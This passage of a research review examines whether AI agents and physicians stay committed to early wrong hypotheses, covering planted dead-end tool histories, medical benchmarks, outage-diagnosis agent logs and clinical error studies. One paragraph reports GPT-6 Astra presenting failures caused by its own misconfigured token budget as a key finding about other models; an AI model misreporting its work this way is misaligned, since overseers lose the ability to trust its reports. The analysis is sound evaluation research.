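No other model came close to this. The other eight that completed the test switched every time after the neutral history, so length had no visible effect on them, though a task that everyone completes can't reveal a small one. After the dead end, GLM-5 switched 17.4 points less often than after the neutral history, Opus 5 15.0 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Luna 3.6. MiniMax M2.5 switched every time. Put the other way round, Opus 5 still left the dead end in 85% of trials. (Claude Fable 5 is missing because its safety filter rejects fabricated tool histories.)

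In the series of 0, 2, 5 and 10 dead-end steps, any growth in commitment is hard to separate from the effect of longer text, because Xiao and Yu ran the neutral comparison only at ten steps. Qwen3-Next's switching rate had already dropped sharply at two steps, while the other models' rates fell slightly or not at all. The early drop suggests that two steps were enough to set Qwen3-Next's direction, which fits a model that follows the latest lead better than one whose commitment builds slowly. The prompt's instruction to continue "from where you left off" may have contributed, because after a dead-end history it directs the agent back to the dead end.

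### Whose dead end it was

In a separate comparison, the agent read a step-by-step summary of the earlier work, described either as the agent's own work so far or as notes from a previous assistant. The description made no detectable difference to how often any of the ten models switched.

These ten null results are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. For Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was zero with a margin of 1.9 points, the same margin as where both rates are known to be 100%, so these three models probably switched in nearly every trial under either label. If so, the summary had not kept them from switching, and there was no persistence for ownership to strengthen. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the work was someone else's, the opposite of favoring its own work, but that difference was not statistically significant.

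The planted tool calls made Opus 5 less likely to switch, while the summary apparently did not. This may be because the two formats differ in length and detail, not only in whether the steps appear as the agent's own actions. A fair test of ownership would keep the full tool calls and change only who made them.

Planted steps have another weakness, which is that the agent never chose them. In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu let the agents do their own searching but rigged the first five searches to favour the dead end. They then checked whether the agent switched once the search tool worked normally:

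| Model | Trials that reached a normal search | Switched, among those |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 62.5% | 77.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 38.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-Next | 12.5% | 96.0% |

Opus 5's rate is almost the same as after a planted dead end, which is some evidence that planting did not distort its behaviour. Qwen3-Next's result is harder to interpret. It switched in 24 of the 25 trials that got far enough for a normal search, but it stopped before that point in the other 175. Those may have been the trials in which it was most confident, or it may stop early whatever it finds. Stopping early would be premature closure, which a measure of switching can't detect.

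### Three points at which agents lose the counter-evidence

Two further comparisons in the same worlds left the work history alone and changed the order of the results or the agent's starting hypothesis.

In the first, a search returned one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one about something else. Moving the misleading document from second place to first raised the rate of wrong answers in nine models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. For Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell whether the rate rose or fell. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order made no detectable difference in nine of the ten.

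Agents reached the wrong answer in different ways. In the 200 trials where the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer 58 times and never gave the wrong answer when it did. It was wrong in 43% of the other trials. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that document in 193 trials and was still wrong in 69% of them. This apparently strong anchoring may instead reflect the limit of three tool calls. An agent that searches once and opens two documents has read one for each side and has no calls left to find out which side has more support. If it then sides with the first document, it is breaking a tie arbitrarily and not clearly overestimating that document's worth.

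The second comparison gives better evidence of error, because the agent was allowed eight calls and the documents differed in quality. Firsthand records from the time named the true author of a work, and later records named someone else. The user either asked only who wrote the work, or also named the wrong person, saying they believed this but were not sure, and asked the agent to check. Xiao and Yu then tracked whether a search found the counter-evidence, whether the agent opened it, and whether the agent's answer agreed with it.

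GPT-5.6 Luna usually failed at the first stage, finding the counter-evidence. Its searches returned counter-evidence in 20.5% of trials with the user's suggestion, compared with 76% without it. This happened because 79% of its queries contained the name the user had suggested, compared with 14% otherwise, and a keyword search returns documents that contain the name. A search engine that matched meanings might have produced a smaller effect. Qwen3-Next mostly found the counter-evidence but opened it in only 25.5% of trials with the suggestion, down from 58% without it. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in 135 of 200 trials and gave the user's wrong answer in 45% of those. Correcting the same wrong answer could therefore require a different search, more reading or better weighing of the evidence. This may be why two added instructions to look at contrary evidence helped some models but made MiniMax M2.5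 worse.

| Model | Less switching after a dead end | More wrong answers with the misleading result first | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 15.0 | 26.0 | None detected |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | 15.0 | None detected |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 21.3 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 45.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 33.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 34.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 21.2 |
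| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 |

All figures are percentage points. The models rank differently across the columns. MiniMax M2.5 was the most affected by result order but was unaffected by a dead end, while Opus 5 did not follow wrong suggestions but was among the more affected by dead ends. One of these tests alone therefore cannot show that a model is stubborn in general.

The suggestion also came from a user, so the loss may reflect deference as much as confirmation bias. In another version, the agent stated its own first guess before searching. This changed accuracy by −6.0 to +9.5 points, and the only statistically significant change was an improvement. But the agent had no knowledge of the fictional world on which to base its guess, so this is a weak test of its attachment to its own hypothesis.

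### Medical cases that arrive in pieces

Agents that search choose what evidence they see, but other experiments fix the evidence and reveal it piece by piece, which makes it easier to tell whether an early answer does lasting harm. For the MINT benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 written cases into short pieces and gave them to 11 models one message at a time. In one version, the diagnostic question came first, with an instruction to wait for enough information before answering, and the model could revise its answer later. In the other, the question came only with the last piece.

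Models often answered too soon. Med42-v2-70B, a model adapted for medicine, answered 99.9% of cases on seeing the question and the options, before any clinical information. Laboratory results were especially likely to prompt an answer. When they arrived in the second message, the model in this test, GPT-5 mini, gave its first answer right then in 75% of cases. On MedQA, the largest of the five sets of cases, the accuracy figures were:

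| Model | Whole case at once | First answer | Final answer, question first | Answer, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

Fang and colleagues stress that holding the question back largely restores accuracy, and a comparison of the second and last columns supports this. But the first answer is only harmful if someone acts on it or the model keeps it. Comparing the last two columns shows whether the model keeps it. GPT-5-mini ended up just as accurate after answering early as after waiting, so its early errors had almost no effect on its final accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better with the question first, although Sonnet 4.6 gave no final answer in 21.7% of those cases, which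 the accuracy figures exclude. Only Med42-v2-70B finished clearly worse with the question first, by 10.7 points, which could be a sign of commitment.

Fang and colleagues also divided the same cases into 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns, which allows a rough test of whether wrong answers become harder to correct as the number of turns grows. With 4 turns, 19.3% of first answers on MedQA were wrong, and in 16.7% of all cases the model went from a wrong first answer to a right final one. It therefore corrected 16.7 / 19.3, or about 87%, of its wrong first answers. The same calculation gives 86% for 8 turns, 87% for 12 and 85% for 16.

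A fourfold increase in turns barely changed how often the model corrected itself. The smaller sets of cases are noisier. On MedBullets, which has 62 cases, the correction rate fell from about 70% with 4 turns to 58% with 16, but each rate is based on about twenty wrong answers. Sixteen short messages are also much shorter than a long agent run, and the total amount of text about the patient stayed the same as the number of turns grew. The later pieces of a case usually settle the diagnosis, and an agent rarely gets counter-evidence that clear.

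### Accepting the evidence but keeping the conclusion

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) run a stricter test with *DERELAB*, a program that generates logic puzzles with invented words. A model might be told that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, then asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium. It then receives new facts one at a time, such as that the Zibber is an exception to the rule. After each fact, the model answers the question again and says whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

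Sadhu and colleagues compared turns on which the model had just answered "yes". GPT-5.1 then answered correctly about 97% of the time when the next fact supported the conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when it defeated the conclusion. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, yet gave the right new answer on only 20.3% of those turns.

This comparison has a flaw that could make a model look as if it sees the evidence and refuses to act on it. After a supporting fact, the right answer is still "yes", so a model that repeats its last answer, or prefers "yes", scores perfectly on those cases and fails whenever the answer should change. Presenting the same facts without the earlier answers would show how much of the gap comes from the history. A model may also reason that a rule about what is "generally" true has become weaker but still holds, whereas the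 scoring treats the rule as defeated.

The order of the two questions also matters. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact before the main question, Gemma-4-31B recognised a weakening fact 26.4% of the time, down from 97.0%, and Qwen3-32B did so 41.4% of the time, down from 80.3%. The correct labels depended partly on the model having just answered the main question, so they are not a reliable sign of what it understood.

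Results on other puzzles are also evidence against a general reluctance to revise. GPT-5-mini's gap of 67 points between supporting and defeating facts disappeared on puzzles about categories and subcategories. It kept its first answer throughout only about 2% of conversations in which the right answer changed, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. Thinking mode cut Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to 1, much as it removed self-conditioning in the running-total task. But reasoning before answering does not always prevent the gap, since GPT-5-mini also does this and still had one.

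### When the first diagnosis is right but incomplete

A correct early hypothesis can still cause errors if it stops the search for a second one. In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), six models interviewed simulated patients who each had between one and four conditions. The models could ask up to 20 questions per patient, and none found the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of consultations.

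They also created patients with two equally severe conditions and had GPT-5.6 interview each patient twice, once starting with findings from the first condition and once with findings from the second. GPT-5.6 identified the condition it was shown first about twice as often as the other. Each condition came first in one of the two interviews, so the difference can't come from one being easier to recognise. Some imbalance is expected, though, because the model is given the opening evidence and has to ask for the rest. In a further experiment, they replaced some of the opening symptoms that belonged to only one condition with symptoms that belonged to both. The model then found the other condition in 51% of interviews instead of 37%.

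The model still missed conditions when Kesmen and colleagues made it continue to 20 questions, so stopping too soon does not fully explain the misses. It found on average 1.3 of two conditions, 1.4 of three and 1.9 of four, and most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. In a group of patients with respiratory diseases, each of its questions removed about half as much uncertainty about a pair of diseases as a simple decision tree's questions did.

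In that group, GPT-5.6 named the exact pair in 17.3% of its own interviews. When a fresh copy of the model read the patient's complete record without an interview, the figure was 26.2%. A basic statistical classifier reading the same records reached 78.6%. The classifier had the advantage of training on similar patients, but the comparison still suggests that removing the history would recover only a small part of what the model missed, and that most of the shortfall lies in how it reads combined evidence. Someone reading a transcript could easily mistake that weakness for anchoring.

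### Which comparisons isolate length

These experiments are easy to cite for more than they tested, because most of them did not change how long the history was:

| Comparison | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals: turn 1 against turn 100, all earlier answers correct | Varied | Fixed |
| Running totals: few or many planted errors before turn 100 | Fixed | Varied |
| Search: no history against ten neutral steps | Varied | No dead end in either |
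| Search: ten neutral steps against ten dead-end steps | Fixed | Varied |
| Search: 0, 2, 5 or 10 dead-end steps | Varied | Varied |
| Search: with or without a user's wrong suggestion | Almost fixed | Varied |
| MINT: the same case in 4 to 16 turns | More turns, same case text | Fixed |
| Search: order of the first results | Fixed | Only the order varied |
| MINT: question first or last | Fixed | Only the timing varied |
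| CLIMB: which condition opens the interview | Not varied | Opening findings varied |
| DERELAB: supporting or defeating facts | Not varied | New evidence varied |

The evidence that the content of a history can keep an agent on the wrong track is much stronger than the evidence that a longer history does so. In the comparisons that changed only length, the running totals involve no hypothesis to hold on to, and the neutral searches contain no wrong lead. MINT does include wrong answers that the model could defend, but the correction rate on the largest set barely changed with length.

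To test whether a longer history makes agents more committed to an earlier hypothesis, researchers could plant the same ten dead-end steps in every run, add 0, 40 or 400 neutral steps, and then show the agent the same counter-evidence. If agents abandoned the dead end less often after more neutral steps, length itself would be making them more committed. They might instead abandon it more often, since the extra text would push the old hypothesis further back in the context. A second test could keep the history at 50 steps and vary how many of them pursued the dead-end hypothesis, to find out whether the amount of work already done on a hypothesis makes it harder to drop.

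## What recorded agent runs show

In a recorded run, the agent forms its own hypotheses and chooses its own searches, often over dozens of steps, and researchers read the log afterwards. These runs are more realistic than tests with a planted history, but researchers have much less control over them.

Much of this work concerns root cause analysis, which means finding the part of a computer system that caused an outage. A fault in one service often shows up in another. For example, a payment page may fail because an order database has stopped accepting new entries. So the first suspicious thing an agent finds is often not the cause. Researchers who injected the fault themselves know which part caused the outage.

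### From logs to failure rates

In a typical study, researchers draw up a list of failure types from a small sample of logs. People or another model then read a larger sample and mark each failure they find. Riddell and colleagues drew their list of 16 failures from 170 outputs and had GPT-5 apply it to 3,073 runs by six open models. For *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 runs on 500 faults in a train-booking system that researchers use for testing. Two team members then read every wrong diagnosis that the agent program ThinkDepth.ai made with two models, 50 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus.

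Such studies can mislead because hard problems produce both long runs and failures. Suppose half of all faults are easy, and an agent takes 30 rounds of tool use on each and gets 95% of these faults right. On the hard half, it takes 60 rounds each and gets 50% right. Its wrong runs will average about 57 rounds and its correct runs about 40, even if the number of rounds has no effect on success at either level of difficulty.

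Hindsight can also distort how someone reads a log. A reader who knows that the database was at fault will notice every time the agent could have checked it and didn't. If the fault had been in the service the agent was examining, the same log might look like a focused investigation. Physicians have the same problem when they review a case knowing how it ended. In both studies, the labeller had access to the right answer. Riddell and colleagues told GPT-5 to treat the answer as "context only" and not to mark a failure just because the agent disagreed with it, but that instruction may not be enough to prevent hindsight bias.

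Agreement between labellers can't rule out hindsight bias, because labellers who share the bias will also agree. Lu's two coders gave identical sets of labels to 144 of the 154 runs, and two of Riddell's team agreed closely when they checked 30 of GPT-5's labelled runs. A better check would be relabelling the same runs with the right answer hidden or replaced by a false one. If the rate of "anchoring" labels then changed, the label would partly be measuring the outcome. Neither study reports such a check.

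### What the anchoring labels count

Riddell and colleagues' rule for anchoring is mainly about how widely an agent investigates. The judge marks anchoring when an agent considers fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or plans to explore several and doesn't follow through. In one of their examples, an agent says it should look at the host machines of three services but looks at only one. It may have fixed on a hypothesis or lost track of its plan. The judge can mark anchoring even if the agent never saw evidence against its hypothesis, so the label does not measure commitment.

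Anchoring, self-contradiction and invalid inference were consistently more common in Llama 3.2 and Command R+ than in the Qwen 3 models. Llama 3.2 was the smallest model in the study, with 3 billion parameters, and Command R+ was the largest, with 104 billion, so size doesn't explain the pattern. Riddell and colleagues suggest that training style may explain it. The two weaker models showed these failures particularly in runs with many steps, although a judge also has more places to find something wrong in a longer log.

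Runs with the anchoring label were at least 15 percentage points less likely to contain a correct diagnosis, a relative drop of at least 45%. Failing to revise a contradicted claim was about as strongly associated with missing the correct diagnosis. But the average run had about five different failures, so it is hard to isolate the effect of anchoring. Some failures were even associated with a higher chance of a correct diagnosis. In one agent design, runs that the judge marked for excessive speculation were about one and a half times as likely to be correct as the rest.

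Riddell and colleagues also tested the models without an agent loop, giving them all the alerts at once and asking for an answer in a single pass. Reasoning failures were generally more strongly linked to wrong answers in this test than in the agent runs. We would expect the opposite if failures caused wrong answers mainly by building up over many steps. The models also did poorly at the task, which limits what we can conclude about current agents. On the harder of the two sets of faults, no model had the full correct diagnosis among its top three guesses more than 9% of the time.

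Lu and colleagues use a stricter label, "anchor lock", for an agent that keeps an early hypothesis despite later conflicting evidence. This is close to commitment as defined here. It appeared in 14 of Sonnet's wrong diagnoses (28.0%) and 36 of Qwen's (34.6%). With so few failures, the difference between these percentages could easily be due to chance. Wrong diagnoses with anchor lock made up 2.8% of Sonnet's 500 runs and 7.2% of Qwen's 500, mostly because Qwen was wrong twice as often.

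Other failures were more common:

| Failure | Sonnet 4.6, share of 50 wrong runs | Qwen3.5-Plus, share of 104 wrong runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what a signal meant, such as which service was calling which | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Named a kind of cause outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |
| Never tested the claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly | 42.0% | 32.7% |
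| Never checked the resources of a specific component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Read silence or missing data as health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |

A run can have several of these, so even when anchor lock occurs, it may not be why the diagnosis was wrong. For instance, if an agent misreads a log line as support for its hypothesis, keeping the hypothesis may be consistent with the evidence as the agent read it.

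Judging how much harm a failure does also requires its rate in correct runs, but all 154 runs were wrong. Lu and colleagues labelled both correct and wrong runs on a second benchmark, where 684 runs covered 57 incidents. Wrong runs averaged 3.29 failure types and correct runs 0.71, and every type was more common in wrong runs. Hindsight could have contributed to that gap. One annotator labelled these runs, and two reviewers accepted or rejected a sample of the labels. The reviewers agreed 97.2% of the time, but because they accepted nearly everything, much of that agreement would be expected by chance. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

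One of Lu's own examples shows that whether a failure is counted can depend on how the label is worded. A disk fault on a storage node had slowed the services that relied on it. The agent, which ran ByteDance's Doubao model, never looked at the storage layer and blamed an advertising service whose signals are always noisy. Lu and colleagues write that the agent "anchors" on the noisy service, but the six failure types they list for the run don't include anchor lock. That fits their definition if the agent never reached any evidence against its choice. The run might well have counted under Riddell's broader rule.

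### Fixation or missing checks

Qwen repeated the same kind of query far more often than Sonnet, which can make an agent look stubborn. Sequences of five consecutive queries tracing calls between services occurred about once per run with Qwen and at most 0.12 times per run with Sonnet. Both models began by scanning for symptoms. Around the middle of the run, Sonnet turned to new kinds of evidence, while Qwen mostly kept searching traces and logs.

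The pattern of errors suggests that Qwen was missing certain checks more than it was attached to its hypotheses. Sonnet checked the resources of a named component in 82.8% of its runs, and Qwen in 16.6%. Qwen was much less accurate on the faults that need this check:

| Type of fault | Qwen3.5-Plus | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Resource faults | 75% | 94% |
| Faults in the Java runtime | 66% | 93% |
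| Network faults | 82% | 89% |
| Faults in web requests | 88% | 87% |

If Qwen generally tended to stick with its hypotheses, it should have done worse on web requests too, but the two models performed equally well there. Lu and colleagues also attribute anchor lock to limited ability. In their account, a model stays with its early hypothesis because it can't combine scattered evidence or can't dig deep enough to rule out distractors. If they are right, telling such a model to keep an open mind will help less than telling it which check to run.

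Lu and colleagues also measured how often an agent followed up what it had just found. Sonnet acted on the previous result in 54.3% of rounds and Qwen in 24.9%. The measure relies on hindsight, so it is an indirect guide to how agents respond to evidence. It counts only results about services on the true path from the fault to the alarm, which the researchers drew from the known answer. An agent that follows a sensible lead elsewhere gets no credit, even if nothing it had seen by then favoured the true path.

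The program around the model can also force an early commitment. With the same Qwen model, ThinkDepth.ai diagnosed 79.2% of faults correctly. GoS, which fixes its hypotheses at the start and has only three retrieval steps to test the most credible one, got 48.2%. OpenRCA, which commits as soon as it can produce an answer, got 46.6%. These programs also differ in other ways, such as the data they can reach, so early commitment may account for only part of the gap. Still, on the second benchmark, changing only the model altered the mix of failures in wrong runs less (a similarity of 0.950) than changing the program did (0.767). An anchoring rate from one of these studies therefore applies to a model inside a particular program, and may not hold for the same model in another.

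### Long runs and failed runs

Wrong runs were longer than correct ones in every program that worked through a case step by step:

| Program and model | Correct diagnoses | Average rounds when correct | Average rounds when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 30.5 | 38.2 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% | 51.3 | 62.7 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% | 43.1 | 50.7 |
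| AIQ, Qwen3.5-Plus | 77.6% | 50.0 | 55.1 |
| TaskWeaver, Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.2% | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| OpenRCA, Qwen3.5-Plus | 46.6% | 6.1 | 6.7 |

Within each row, longer runs do worse, but the Qwen programs with longer runs do better than the other Qwen programs because they keep investigating where the others stop. Pooling all the Qwen runs could therefore show almost any relation between length and success, depending on how many runs came from each program.

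Lu and colleagues attribute the extra rounds in wrong runs to unproductive search, but harder cases could also produce this pattern. They measured difficulty by the number of links between the faulty service and the service that raised the alarm. In ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen's accuracy fell from 85.5% with two links to 57.1% with five. Sonnet's was 88.2% with two links and 85.7% with five, so a long causal chain doesn't greatly reduce every agent's accuracy. Judging from the percentages, only 21 cases seem to have had five links. Comparing the lengths of correct and wrong runs with the same number of links would partly control for difficulty, but Lu and colleagues give run lengths only for all cases together.

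They do have data for a better one. In a separate test, they ran ThinkDepth.ai with Doubao five times on each of 400 incidents. It was right 43.5% of the time on average, and it solved 62.3% of the incidents at least once. The difference of 18.8 points comes from wrong runs on incidents that it solved in some other attempt. An incident of that kind can have at most four wrong runs out of five, so there must be at least

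18.8% / 0.8 = 23.5%

of incidents, or 94, on which the agent was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Comparing run lengths within those incidents would hold difficulty fixed.

A difference found that way would not show whether a long history made the agent go wrong, or whether the history grew long because the agent went wrong early and found nothing. Extra rounds are not harmful in themselves. When Lu and colleagues added a set of checks to the agent on the same 400 incidents, its average run grew from 14.1 to 18.7 rounds and its accuracy rose to 52.5%.

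### Finding the step where a run goes wrong

An error may become visible well after the step that caused it. In another of Lu's examples, the agent reached the faulty service between steps 37 and 40 but never looked at its metrics. It went back to the service that had raised the alarm and blamed that one instead. A labeller would probably put the error at about step 40, when the agent left the faulty service. But the agent could have left because of something much earlier that made the other service seem the more likely cause.

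A log can't show which error was decisive, because it records only one continuation. Replaying the run can, as it did in the matplotlib case. Rerunning the agent many times from each of steps 10, 20 and 37 of the outage run would show whether it still had a fair chance of succeeding when it reached the faulty service. If it did, the missing check was the decisive error. If its chances had already gone by step 20, the missing check was only the point where the earlier error became visible.

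Replays are difficult on live systems because the same injected fault can produce different symptoms each time. *Cloud-OpsBench* avoids this by saving the state of a failed system and the answers to the diagnostic queries it supports. It saves an average of 599 answers per case for its smaller system and 1,708 for the larger. Different agents, and repeat runs of the same agent, therefore investigate identical evidence, so differences between runs can't come from the system behaving differently.

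### Right answers on incomplete evidence

Studies that cover only wrong diagnoses miss the agents that stopped investigating early but were still right. Cloud-OpsBench can detect these agents because each of its 754 cases comes with a list of facts an investigation should establish, and a program checks whether the agent obtained them. The list allows for different routes, so a case might require fact 1 together with either fact 2 or both facts 3 and 4. The program uses only tool calls and their results, so an agent can't pass by describing its reasoning persuasively.

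GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of all cases on one system and 29.4% on the other. None of the eleven models diagnosed more than 78% of cases correctly on the first system or 68% on the second, so at least 42% of GPT-5's correct diagnoses on the first and 43% on the second lacked complete evidence.

That rate of early stopping is high, but it doesn't necessarily show premature closure. The required evidence has to connect the reported symptom to the underlying fault, partly because engineers need that connection for reports and repairs. An agent that finds a wrong password in a configuration file may have good reason to be nearly certain before it has traced every service in between. Annotators also knew the fault when they listed the required evidence, so hindsight affects the standard even though a program applies it. One could distinguish justified confidence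 from luck by counting how often GPT-5 was right across all the runs in which it stopped at the same incomplete stage. If it was right in 95% of them, stopping there was reasonable for a diagnosis, though perhaps not for a repair.

### Settled does not mean wrong

Labels depend on what an agent writes, but an agent may settle on an answer before it writes anything definite. Mehta and Datta looked for signs of this inside the model. They ran an agent repeatedly on the same questions and compared its hidden states (the numbers the model computes internally) at step 4. On questions where these states were more alike from run to run, the agent's behaviour tended to vary less. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity at step 4 accounts for about 12% (0.35 squared) of the differences in variability between questions.

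Even that may be partly due to shared evidence. If every run has found the same document by step 4, the model is reading nearly the same text each time. That alone will make its hidden states similar, and may make its later behaviour similar too. A test would have to compare runs with the same evidence but different written hypotheses, or with different evidence but the same written hypothesis.

Confidently wrong runs looked just as settled as correct ones, so even a reliable measure of settling would not measure error. Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and settles early on 60 of those, and also on 25 of the 30 it gets wrong. A monitor that flags every settled run will flag 85, of which 25, or 29%, are wrong. That is slightly worse than picking runs at random, which would find errors 30% of the time. The monitor might still be useful for deciding when to show the agent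 counter-evidence, since the agent's response would then help separate correct runs from wrong ones.

### First attempts in research work

The agents in the outage studies are now several model generations old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested newer agents on tasks from its own staff's work, and one result resembles early commitment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

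A careful researcher would have asked whether the setup was at fault, and could have found out by rerunning with a larger budget. But the example doesn't show GPT-6 Astra defending its interpretation. To test that, someone would have to tell it that the failed runs had hit the limit and see whether it withdrew the finding.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the next round of tests met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This result doesn't show that the models held on to their first attempts. A model that submits a poor first attempt may never have considered a second, may have wrongly judged the first good enough, or may have been unable to produce anything better. Only the misjudgement comes close to commitment, and even then the model may be just as poor at judging work that isn't its own.

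Relying on a first attempt is sometimes the right policy. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier version of one of these models, usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Whether a model revises too little depends on how good its first attempts are and how often a second attempt is better.

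## How physicians hold on to a wrong diagnosis

Medical researchers have reviewed the records of failed cases and run experiments in which students and physicians start from a misleading clue. Both kinds of study suggest that an early wrong diagnosis can mislead clinicians, but researchers still disagree about why.

### How common wrong diagnoses are

In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 347 patients admitted to general internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022. Physicians missed an opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis in 52 of them, or 15%. Of those 52 patients, 43 came to some harm and 5 to major harm, such as death or permanent disability. Physicians failed to consider the correct diagnosis, or considered it late, in 40 cases, and gave too much weight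 to another diagnosis in 26.

One patient had a fever, a fast heartbeat and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The team diagnosed erysipelas, a skin infection, and started antibiotics. A blood test then raised the possibility of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The patient's allergy ruled out the usual scan, so the team gave blood thinners as a precaution. When the patient deteriorated overnight, the team blamed the suspected clot. The patient actually had necrotising fasciitis, an infection that rapidly destroys tissue, and needed emergency surgery the next morning. Blood-filled blisters can be a warning sign of this disease, but it is unclear from the case summary whether the team knew that and discounted it or didn't know.

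The 15% figure depends on how reviewers define and recognise an error. A recent US study with similar methods found 7%, and Marx and colleagues suggest that the broader definition in their own study may explain part of the difference. Their two reviewers also disagreed often. Working separately, both marked an error in only 18 cases. After discussion, another 32 disputed cases were also classed as errors.

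Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, studied 100 known errors collected from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. They found cognitive factors in 74% of cases and system problems, such as poor communication, in 65%. Seven cases had neither, so 46 must have had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

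The study by Graber and colleagues is the best-known evidence that physicians err by settling on a diagnosis too early. But they studied only errors, so they couldn't measure how much more often physicians stop early when they are wrong than when they are right. Lu's team had the same limitation because all 154 runs it studied were wrong.

Students show a different pattern. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) gave 88 students eight computer-based cases of breathlessness and sorted their 304 wrong diagnoses using a modified version of Graber's categories. Poor diagnostic skills, such as misreading an X-ray, accounted for 24% of the errors, inadequate knowledge for 16%, and premature closure for only 10%.

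The two studies' findings may differ because students know less than physicians. They may also differ because Braun's team had better information. The software recorded every screen a student opened, and the students explained each diagnosis in writing. Braun and colleagues suggest that Graber's reviewers may have mistaken some gaps in knowledge for premature closure.

They also write that premature closure increases with expertise, which would be surprising if ignorance caused it. But these figures are shares of all errors, so closure's share can rise simply because physicians make fewer errors of other kinds. Suppose students make 40 errors from lack of knowledge and 10 from premature closure per 1,000 cases, while experienced physicians make 5 and 10. The share due to closure rises from 20% to 67%, although both groups close too early equally often.

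### Starting from someone else's wrong diagnosis

An experiment can avoid these problems by giving some clinicians a wrong diagnosis at the start and comparing them with others who see the same patient without it. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, did this with a mannequin that simulated a patient having a heart attack. An operator spoke for the patient, who said he had phoned his family physician about chest pain and breathlessness. Only the family physician's reported opinion varied:

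| What the family physician suspected | Students who diagnosed a heart attack | Physicians who did |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency, with no diagnosis named | 92% | 95% |
| A heart attack (correct) | 94% | Not tested |
| A pulmonary embolism (wrong) | 27% | 65% |

A family physician's opinion deserves some weight, even over the phone, but a few ordinary questions were enough to find the right diagnosis. Nearly everyone who heard no diagnosis at the start worked it out within four minutes. Among those who were first told the wrong diagnosis, pulmonary embolism, 60% of students and 26% of physicians also diagnosed pulmonary embolism.

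The students in this group had an extra minute to check the suggestion, but they asked a median of seven questions, the same as the students who had heard no diagnosis. The median student asked about or examined only one thing specific to pulmonary embolism, the suggested diagnosis, compared with three for the median physician.

More probing might not have helped, though. Participants who reached the right diagnosis had not probed the wrong one significantly more than those who missed it. Students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread, two questions that help identify a heart attack, were more likely to be right. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that finding evidence for the correct diagnosis mattered more than testing the one they had heard.

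A full electrocardiogram, a routine test that records the heart's electrical activity, would probably have revealed the heart attack even if the participant suspected something else. In the wrong-diagnosis groups, 91% of physicians either made the right diagnosis or ordered this test, compared with 54% of students.

The physician results come from only 44 people, because Meyer and colleagues stopped that part of the trial early when an interim analysis showed a clear effect on diagnosis. Stopping a trial at that point tends to exaggerate the effect. The wrong diagnosis came from another doctor, so the trial is closer to a test of diagnostic momentum than of physicians defending their own diagnoses. It therefore isn't evidence that people favour a hypothesis because they thought of it themselves.

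### Reading time as a sign of premature closure

A misleading detail in a patient's history could cause a wrong diagnosis in at least two ways. The physician may settle on the diagnosis it suggests and skim the rest of the history (premature closure), which should save time. Or the detail may add another hypothesis for the physician to weigh, which should take longer.

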